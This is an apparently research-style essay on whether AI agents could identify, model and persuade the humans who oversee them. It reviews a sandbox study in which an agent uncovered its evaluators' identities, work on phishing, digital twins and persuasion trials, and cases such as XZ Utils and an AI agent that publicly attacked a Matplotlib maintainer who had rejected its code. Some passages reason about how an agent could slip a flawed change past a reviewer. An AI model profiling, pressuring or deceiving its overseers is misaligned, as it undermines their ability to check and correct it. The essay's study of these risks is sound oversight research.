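The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run the most direct test of whether an agent can identify an overseer. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes the experiment, which used an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The researchers placed it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems and data. The agent identified AISI, inferred the full name of the employee operating the agent, and reconstructed a timeline of part of the institute's research. After each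 round, the researchers tried to close the gaps that had exposed this information, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover it.

The researchers prompted the agent to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it, so the experiment shows what an agent can find when asked. It is not evidence that an agent working on a coding task would investigate its operator on its own initiative. AISI also describes only one deployment, so its account gives no success rate. Still, a full name and an employer are roughly what Paleka and colleagues' agent needs to start a dossier.

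### Who falls for phishing

Knowing who someone is would be more useful to an agent if it also revealed how they will react. Phishing researchers have long looked for personal traits that predict who will click, but their findings on age conflict. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites studies of companies in which older people were more vulnerable, and another study that did not find this. It also cites one in which younger people were more likely to open the email, while older people were more likely to go on to the fake website. *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing*, which analysed surveys of five national populations, found younger people somewhat more susceptible. The study that Staloch (2023) describes in *younger more extroverted and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable* also found higher susceptibility among younger people, as well as among extroverted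 and agreeable people.

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, blame the conflicting results on the lack of a standard measure of susceptibility. The choice of message is probably another reason, since a fake parcel notice and a fake invoice will catch different people. Success rates vary so much between messages that the variation can easily hide differences between people. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, found an average success rate of 21% across the field experiments in 48 papers, but the experiments described earlier had rates from under 4% to 72%.

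*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing* also found that two other traits significantly predicted susceptibility: willingness to share personal data and the score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. But even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant in samples of this size, so an agent would need to know how strong each relationship is.

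*Why do people get phished?* reports a much more impressive figure, with a model that explained nearly 50% of the variation in susceptibility among people targeted by a real phishing attempt. But the model is about how recipients process an email, including how much attention they pay to signs of urgency, which an attacker cannot observe before sending it. The study also found that people who receive a lot of email are more susceptible, and an office agent with access to the mailbox could measure email volume in advance.

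### Why 82% accuracy can be worse than knowing nothing

Past behaviour is an alternative to personality for predicting someone's choices. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. They clicked on 12.47% of the emails. People who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.04% of the time, roughly double the 9.25% rate for people who hadn't.

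Suppose an agent predicts that each of 1,000 employees will do the same thing in the next campaign as in the last one. At the average rate, about 125 of them clicked last time and 875 did not.

| | Click next time | Do not click next time |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked last time (125) | 25 | 100 |
| Did not click last time (875) | 81 | 794 |

The agent's prediction is right for the 25 people who click again and the 794 who again do not, or 819 out of 1,000 (82%). Only 106 people click in the new campaign, so predicting that nobody will click, which requires no information about the employees, is right for 894 people (89%). Using each person's history therefore makes the agent less accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

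An earlier click explains only about 1% of the variation in later clicks. This is the squared correlation, which would be 100% if the first click determined the second. A longer history would probably predict better than one campaign. The figure may also understate how habitual clicking is, because clicking immediately opened a page of training material, and some people may have learned from it.

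The history is still useful to an attacker. If he emails the 125 people who clicked last time, he can expect 25 clicks, compared with about 13 from 125 employees picked at random. Accuracy hides this advantage because it counts a correctly predicted click the same as a correctly predicted non-click. A weak predictor can therefore be useful for choosing among people, including reviewers, even when it is a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

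### Simulating a particular person

Researchers have also tried to create digital twins by giving a language model as much information as possible about one person and asking it to answer questions as that person would. In the best-known early attempt, reported in 2024, Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to conduct two-hour interviews with 1,052 adults in the United States. The resulting simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, "85% as accurately" as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

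The 85% figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulations got right. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that gets 68% right scores 85%.

The November 2026 version of the study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and shows more clearly how much the personal information adds. Guessing the most common answer to each survey question is right 59.3% of the time. A simulation given only a person's demographic details, such as age and political views, does only slightly better, at 60.4%. With the interview and the person's answers to other surveys, accuracy rises to 72.8%. When asked again two weeks later, participants repeated their own answers 79.5%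 of the time.

Personal information therefore closes about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency:

$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67.$$

This is a substantial gain, but on the ratio scale from 2024, always guessing the most common answer would already score about 75% (59.3 / 79.5).

When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, the accuracy of simulations based on the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions in their interviews, and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. An overseer who talks to an AI assistant every day could easily reveal as much in a few weeks, though mostly about work.

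Predictions were much worse for decisions that involved money. Participants played five economic games in which their choices affected what they earned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used interviews and surveys missed a participant's actual choice by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so they were not choosing at random. Park and colleagues found that the simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most. They suggest that interviews may capture what people say they value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

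### Tests on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. Its participants came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public collection of answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions each. The twins in that earlier project scored about 72% on questions held back for testing, or 88% of the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers, but the researchers did not compare them with simulations given only demographic data. Peng and colleagues added this comparison and invited the participants to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

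They measure accuracy by how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833, although its answer is wrong. Even random answers scored 0.629 on average. The table compares the results with those of Park and colleagues.

| What the researchers predicted | No personal information | Demographics only | Detailed personal data | Person's own retest |
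|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey answers (share correct) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Choices in economic games (average error, lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Outcomes of 19 new studies (closeness) | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 | – |

In the new studies, giving a model hundreds of a person's answers improved closeness by 0.014 over telling it nothing about the person, and by almost nothing over giving it only demographics. The twins were better at ranking people. Their answers correlated with the participants' answers at 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did clearly better than GPT-4.1, the model they started with.

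*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis of the same collection that found a similar result. Twins with 500 of a person's own answers scored 0.757, while twins with only demographics scored 0.765. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in ranking.

A German study had more success. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a household survey that has run for 41 years, then tested the twins on 183 other questions from the survey. The best twins scored 78.8% for closeness, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well random guesses would score. Their best correlation, 0.59, is easier to interpret because a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot rank people at all. It corresponds to about 35% of the variation between people.

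The German twins probably did better because the test questions resembled the information they already had. Someone's earlier answers about work and family are good predictors of their other answers on those topics. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, where a personality test or a set of economic preferences was less informative. The results of Park and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since simulations built from surveys were better at predicting attitudes, and those built from interviews were better at predicting people's background and work.

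Peng and colleagues found that the twins tended to know too much, showing perfect knowledge on factual questions that the real participants sometimes got wrong. This error matters particularly for oversight, because a simulated code reviewer might notice a bug that the real reviewer would miss. An agent that relied on the simulation would overestimate her and might not realise that it could have got a flaw past her. Records of bugs she had missed would correct this error.

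### Forecasting the votes of named judges

Survey answers differ greatly from official decisions. The closest well-studied case is the US Supreme Court, whose justices vote publicly under their own names. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) describes a statistical model that used only information available before each decision. Across nearly two centuries, it correctly predicted 71.9% of more than 240,000 individual votes and 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes.

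These figures also need to be compared with a baseline. The Court often takes a case because it is inclined to overturn the lower court's ruling, and in recent decades it has overturned roughly two thirds of the rulings it reviewed. Someone who knows nothing about the justices could therefore be right about that often by always predicting reversal. Over the last century of the data, Katz and colleagues' model beat a simple baseline, which they had tuned with hindsight, by nearly 5%.

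Legal experts do not necessarily predict court decisions better than a simple model. For the Supreme Court term that began in 2002, Ruger, Kim and colleagues compared experts' forecasts with those of a model that used six general features of each case. The model predicted 75% of case outcomes correctly and the experts 59%, although the two were about equally good at predicting individual justices' votes. In a 2017 study, Katz and colleagues pooled the forecasts of thousands of tournament participants and predicted 80.8% of case outcomes correctly. This was well above the baseline of about two thirds, but almost one in five predictions was still wrong.

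Few people leave a better record of their decisions than a Supreme Court justice, who may vote on thousands of cases and explain many of those votes in writing. If forecasters improve on a simple rule by only 5 to 15 percentage points when predicting justices' votes, a dossier from the web is unlikely to do much better for a code reviewer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Court selects difficult cases on which lower courts have often disagreed. Most code changes are routine, which makes a reviewer's decisions easier to predict but also makes the simple rule more accurate.

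### From facts about a person to one decision

Finding facts about a person has become cheaper much faster than predicting their decisions has become easier. Paleka and colleagues' agent can write a dossier for about $100 that its subject considers highly accurate. But in Peng and colleagues' tests, hundreds of carefully collected answers barely improved predictions about new situations. Two-hour interviews also did not improve predictions in the economic games.

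Part of the gap will remain however much an agent knows, because people are inconsistent. If someone changes one survey answer in five within two weeks, no profile can predict all of her answers. A reviewer's decision also depends on how tired she is and what else is waiting for her approval. An agent could observe some of this while working with her, but it would not find it in a dossier.

Much of the rest is predictable without a profile. In Peng and colleagues' test, the model given no information about the participants came within 0.014 of the one given hundreds of their answers. An agent could assume that most reviewers approve a short change that passes its tests, and it would usually be right. If a reviewer approves 95% of changes, predicting approval every time is 95% accurate. But the agent still wouldn't know which flaws she would catch, which it would need to know to get a bad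 change past her.

A reviewer's earlier decisions on similar changes are probably the most useful information for predicting her next one. The German twins similarly predicted answers well from earlier answers on the same subjects. None of the studies described here tried to predict a reviewer's next decision from her past reviews, so how well it would work is unknown. It could work better than predicting opinions, because a habit such as never opening configuration files may hardly vary from week to week.

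An agent that writes its own proposals also has an advantage over someone who forecasts court cases, because it can draft 20 versions of a change and submit the one it predicts is most likely to pass. Even a weak prediction, no better than the one from past phishing clicks, would raise its chances somewhat. The data it needs are in the company's review system, where a web search would not find them.

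## Persuasion trials that compare tailored with untailored messages

An agent that correctly predicts a person's decision may still be unable to change it. Persuasion trials test whether using facts about people helps to change what they think or do.

A trial isolates the effect of tailoring if it randomly assigns listeners to hear the same persuader argue the same position either with or without facts about the listener. If the untailored version is also the best the persuader can produce without those facts, the difference between the two results is the value of a profile, $V$.

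Many trials depart from this design. Some compare a message that fits the listener with one written for the opposite kind of person, so the difference in effect includes any harm the bad fit does to the second message. Others compare an AI system that has personal data with a human who has none, so both the persuader and the access to data differ.

### Messages matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from a field experiment on Facebook advertising, published by Matz and colleagues in 2017, that reached over 3.5 million people. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, they predicted users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and showed them ads designed to suit those traits. The tailored ads were more persuasive, judging by what people bought.

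Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software influences who sees each ad. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a comparison of two ads is valid only if similar mixes of users see both, but advertising platforms deliver each ad to the users they expect to respond to it. Suppose keen shoppers click on 4% of ads and everyone else on 1%, whatever the ad says. If keen shoppers make up 60% of one ad's audience and 30% of the other's, the click rates will be 2.8% and 1.9%. The first ad will appear almost 50% more effective, although the wording made no difference.

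In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software could threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that it was unlikely to explain the pattern of their results. They may be right, but their experiment is still weaker evidence than one that assigns messages to people entirely at random.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues avoided this problem by using survey participants. They ran seven tests with 1,788 people in total, but only the last compared tailored ads with generic ones. The others compared messages written for different personalities or moral values, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell whether matching a message to the reader made it more persuasive or mismatching made it less so.

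The last test involved 297 returning participants whose personalities had been measured months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to that person's most pronounced trait. It also wrote generic ads for the same products. Each participant rated a tailored and a generic ad for each product in random order, so the first ratings give a fair comparison.

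The tailored Rome ads scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale, and people said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For the sneakers, both differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Tailoring alone may not explain the Rome result, because all three tailored ads in the published examples are noticeably longer than the generic one. Participants spent no money, and across the seven tests, the effects on willingness to pay were usually weaker than those on ad ratings.

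Matz and colleagues planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile but dropped the idea because the model wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message. The small language models in the German phishing trial also made poor use of long profiles.

Research on political ads has found similar advantages. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies of ads tailored to personality, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that a warning did not remove the advantage. However, the warning experiments compared ads that matched a person's openness to experience with ads that did not, so they do not show how a matched ad would compare with a good generic one.

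### GPT-4 with and without facts about its opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly assigned 900 people to ten-minute online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent, whether human or GPT-4, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

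After the debate, the researchers measured how much participants agreed with their opponent's side. The table shows how the odds of greater agreement changed relative to debates against a human who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | baseline | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | +81.2% |

The rise of 81.2% is the study's headline result, and the only one in the table that differs significantly from the baseline. But it compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it. Part of the rise may come from replacing the human with GPT-4, and only the rest from the data:

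$$1.812 \approx 1.219 \times 1.487.$$

Giving GPT-4 personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%) compared with GPT-4 without it. Because of a calculation error, the original paper reported a P value of 0.04 and called this difference statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the P value to 0.07 and withdrew the conclusion that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

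The corrected result leaves open the possibility that tailoring worked. A 48.7% increase in the odds would mean that, when the two versions of GPT-4 had different effects, the one with the data was more persuasive about 60% of the time. But each version took part in only 150 debates, too few to distinguish an effect of this size from chance.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Its arguments had very similar linguistic features whether or not it had the data. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which may have made the choice of argument matter more than it would in a long conversation.

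### Large trials that found small effects

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use data about individual participants in real time to write political messages for them. The messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than GPT-4's untargeted ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in two studies on controversial US political issues, that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

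Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the Rome ads, warned against concluding from the first of these trials that AI cannot make tailoring more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. Their trial had tested one model, one prompting method and only demographic data, and they had already suggested that the result might be a lower bound.

The largest trial so far tested more models and more ways of tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

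The researchers tailored the models' arguments in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on earlier conversations labelled with personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and party affiliation. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

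| Change to the persuader | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
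| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Tailoring therefore had a real effect, but the effect of prompting the models to give facts and evidence was about five times as large. Models given only the basic prompt, which told them to be as persuasive as they could, moved opinions by 8.34 points. Personal data would add about a twentieth to that.

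This comparison may understate what a better profile could do. The models with personal data were given a person's age, politics and opinion on the issue, but not which arguments had changed that person's mind before. Participants also revealed things about themselves as they talked, and even the models without personal data could respond to those. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information added beyond what a model could pick up in a few minutes of conversation.

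### Persuading strangers with more information

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans without a profile. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations between strangers. In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after each conversation.

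The human persuaders had considerable advantages. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies and were paid for eight hours of research on them. The best could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

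These results go beyond earlier findings. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. Those studies used older models, and only one of the 12 effects analyzed involved personal data.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

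Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage in changing opinions to how much information they deliver quickly. The AI systems replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers therefore limited some of the AI systems to about the debaters' length and speed. The systems without this limit had a 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had since received eight more hours of coaching, but the limited systems had no advantage.

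The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no remaining advantage for AI over humans.

The researchers assigned the limit on length and speed at random, so their test of it provides good evidence. The evidence on the number of claims is weaker because nobody varied that number while holding everything else constant. Shorter, slower replies may also differ in other ways, such as how polished they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues did not repeat the test with donations, so the AI system may have raised more money for other reasons.

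They offer several explanations for why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may itself make a case look strong. More claims may also give each listener a better chance of hearing the argument they find most convincing, in which case a large amount of information could partly replace knowledge of the listener. For example, if each claim had an independent 5% chance of changing a particular person's mind, and a profile helped the persuader choose claims with a 10% chance, then two claims chosen without the profile would be about as likely to persuade that person as one chosen with it.

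| Claims in the conversation | Chance of success without a profile | Chance of success with a profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 26 points |
| 37 | 85% | 98% | 13 points |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a profile could matter less to a persuader who can make many arguments. It could matter more when a system has to be brief, as GPT-4 did in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues.

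A system that knows nothing about its listener can therefore still be very persuasive, and withholding personal data would leave this ability largely intact. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Listeners who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up.

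### When tailoring makes a message less persuasive

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested the effect of tailoring messages to the wrong traits. In two experiments with 1,300 Americans in total, participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could share a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person who differed from the participant on all four.

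In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, which used the same AI-written posts, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain of 2.6 percentage points over generic posts was worth about a quarter of a cent.

In both experiments, participants rated falsely tailored AI posts as less persuasive than generic ones. Correctly tailored posts did not differ measurably from generic ones. A study that compared only correct with false tailoring would have reported a clear benefit from correct tailoring, even though the whole difference came from false tailoring making posts less persuasive. The advantages found for ads that match the viewer's personality could have the same cause.

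The false posts were an extreme case because every attribute was wrong. A real profile usually contains a few mistakes among many correct facts, and a persuader can leave out any details that seem doubtful.

Even correct tailoring can be counterproductive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether they would approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a fictional flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, and the participants decided again. The assistant drew on the same pre-written arguments for everyone, but it told some participants that it would explain the arguments in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and used suitable analogies.

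The neutral-toned assistant without this tailoring reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis alone, but combining the two did not. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and tailoring had no detectable effect on these decisions.

This is a strict test of tailoring because the arguments stayed the same. It is also one of the few trials to ask people to approve something. But the assistant tailored its explanations openly, in a sentence where it told people what it was doing. It did not use what it knew to choose which facts to mention or leave out, and a profile of a code reviewer would probably be most useful for making that choice.

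### Trials that change more than the personal data

Some striking results come from trials that do not isolate the effect of personal data. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose among products or ways of coping with an emotional problem, and then to discuss the options with an assistant based on GPT-4o. One version of the assistant tried to help them, a second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

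In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants. The paper reports the helpful assistant's rate as 28.3% in the detailed results and 35.8% in the summary, but the difference is large with either figure. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

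All three assistants, including the helpful one, received the participant's personality traits. The trial therefore measures the effect of a hidden harmful goal, not of giving the assistants the traits. The researchers told the manipulative assistants to consider vulnerabilities associated with the traits, which may have made them more effective. Testing this would have required another group, whose assistant had the same harmful goal but didn't know the traits. Giving an assistant a list of manipulation techniques did not increase the rate of harmful choices, so the hidden goal was enough to do considerable damage without expert instructions.

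In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it without mentioning the measurements.

Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, including those held after the researchers told participants about the measurements, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

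In the conversations without signals, however, the researchers removed both the data and the instruction to infer and adapt. A chatbot that attends more closely to someone's mood might be more persuasive even if the data are useless. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92%, and a more assertive style might be more persuasive whoever the listener is.

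A preliminary test casts some doubt on this explanation. Judges recognised emotional adaptation in almost every reply written with both the signals and the instruction, but in only 15% of those written with the instruction alone. The signals therefore affected what the chatbot wrote, but the test did not measure whether they made its replies more persuasive. A better control would have kept the instruction and supplied another person's signals. Because the sample was so small, the result justifies running that experiment but is not evidence that a chatbot can use someone's pulse to change their mind.

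### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over to ordinary life

Most of this evidence comes from paid volunteers in online surveys, and researchers disagree on what it reveals about ordinary life. *Unjustified generalization*, a commentary on social psychology, argues that generalizing from laboratory studies to the real situations that inspired them is a more fundamental threat to the field than researchers' political bias.

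Effects are likely to be weaker outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people would spend 14 minutes, the typical length of their policy conversations, in a text discussion with a stranger without being paid. A persuader must first reach people and get their attention, and how many people see a message can matter more than how convincing it is. The experiments also involved low stakes and no existing relationships, so the AI systems never competed with a trusted friend or doctor.

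The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect when participants made a new decision about 4.5 months later.

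On the other hand, an effect that is still measurable after several months is hard to explain by carelessness or a wish to please the researchers. Donations are also real behaviour, even when the sum is small. And fading matters less if one decision is enough. If a code reviewer approves a harmful change right after reading a persuasive description, it matters little that she would have changed her mind a month later. She is also paid to read the description, so the agent doesn't have to compete for her attention the way a political campaign does.

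Short trials could also underestimate the influence of a system that someone uses every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants, the chatbot used a survey they had completed or summaries of their earlier conversations. Mainly repeated contact, rather than the personal information, changed how close participants felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they found it. The study did not test whether the chatbot became better at changing people's minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effects they found.

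The results for tailoring itself are harder to generalise, because a real persuader may have much better data than the persuaders in these trials had. Most trials used a handful of demographic facts or personality traits. None gave a model a record of a person's past decisions and asked it to change that person's next decision. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is the phishing trial in Germany, where tailored emails had a click rate 4.5 percentage points higher than generic ones among comparable staff. That is consistent with a modest effect on people who don't know they are being tested.

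## Cases in which people or AI agents targeted a particular gatekeeper

Three recent cases involved maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and copy. Their approval could have harmed many other people, whereas participants in persuasion trials rarely have much at stake when they change their minds. A maintainer decides which proposed changes, called pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, become part of the program. If a maintainer merges (accepts) a harmful change, it can reach everyone who installs the next version. Maintainers do much of this work in public, so a stranger can study years of their decisions and correspondence.

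### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, who had designed its file format with some help in the 2000s, decided which changes to accept. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) calls him the "lone unpaid engineer" in charge.

Collin described his situation on the project's public mailing list, where anyone could read about it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) collects the messages. In May 2022, he apologised for slow replies and wrote that his resources were too limited. In June, he added that long-term mental health issues had affected how much he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

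By then, someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending Collin useful changes for seven months. In April 2022, a newcomer called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's changes were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Kumar later wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Another participant, Dennis Ens, responded sympathetically to Collin's remark about his health, told him "its important to be aware of your own limits", and suggested that he hand over part of the work. Many of the email addresses these newcomers used appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented the people behind them.

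The campaign worked. At the end of June 2022, Collin called Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of December, Tan was adding code directly and, as The Intercept (2024) explains, no longer needed anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run any command on affected computers without logging in. Tan placed it among test files that nobody was likely to review carefully. The compromised version had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, two well-known versions of Linux, when the developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor in late March.

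Of the three cases, Ens's use of Collin's health is the clearest example of a personal fact being used against a gatekeeper. But the order of events suggests that it was not decisive. Collin wrote on 19 May that Tan might get a bigger role, almost three weeks before he mentioned his health on the list. When he wrote that, he had seen months of competent help from Tan and a few complaints about delays, which could have swayed many overworked maintainers. The attacker also seems to have learned about Collin's health only because he mentioned it in reply to the pressure, so a web search beforehand might not have found it.

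Knowing that Collin was alone and overstretched may have helped the attacker choose a target more than it helped persuade him. According to an Ars Technica article that Schneier quotes, Tan's first known contribution, in 2021, went to a different project. It replaced a function with a less secure one, and nobody noticed at the time. The attacker may have tried several projects before spending more than two years on Collin's, although how they chose it is unknown.

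Later gatekeepers took much less effort to persuade. On 25 March 2024, another apparently invented user asked Debian to adopt the newest compromised version, and messages from other unknown addresses supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later. Installing the latest release of a trusted program is routine, so personal information about Debian's staff would probably not have helped much.

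### Matplotlib, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who review proposed changes to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he closed a pull request from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, the same software that AISI used in its identification experiment. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed it because the project requires a human to be involved in every new code contribution, and because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners, to help them join the project.

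The agent could look up Shambaugh's work on GitHub and anything else he had published under his own name. There was less to find than for many people, because he had removed his personal information from commercial data brokers and was careful about what he posted. The agent's research also led to obvious factual errors.

The agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh on its own blog, then linked to the post in the discussion of the closed request. In the post, it accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh understood this as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Unlike the XZ attacker, the agent was open about what it wanted, and it tried to make him worse off for refusing.

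Shambaugh did not give in. He spent hours that day writing a public reply, and the agent later posted an apology. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making even on technical grounds, because the speedup was too fragile and varied between machines.

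The agent's knowledge of Shambaugh did not get its code approved, and knowing more about him probably would not have helped, because he refused the code under project policy. The agent's post had to name him to threaten his reputation, but the strangers who took its side were responding to a well-written complaint, and most of them probably knew nothing else about him. However, Shambaugh describes himself as unusually well prepared. He knew how such agents worked and could tell that the post came from one, not from an obsessive human who might hurt him. Another volunteer might have been frightened into approving the code.

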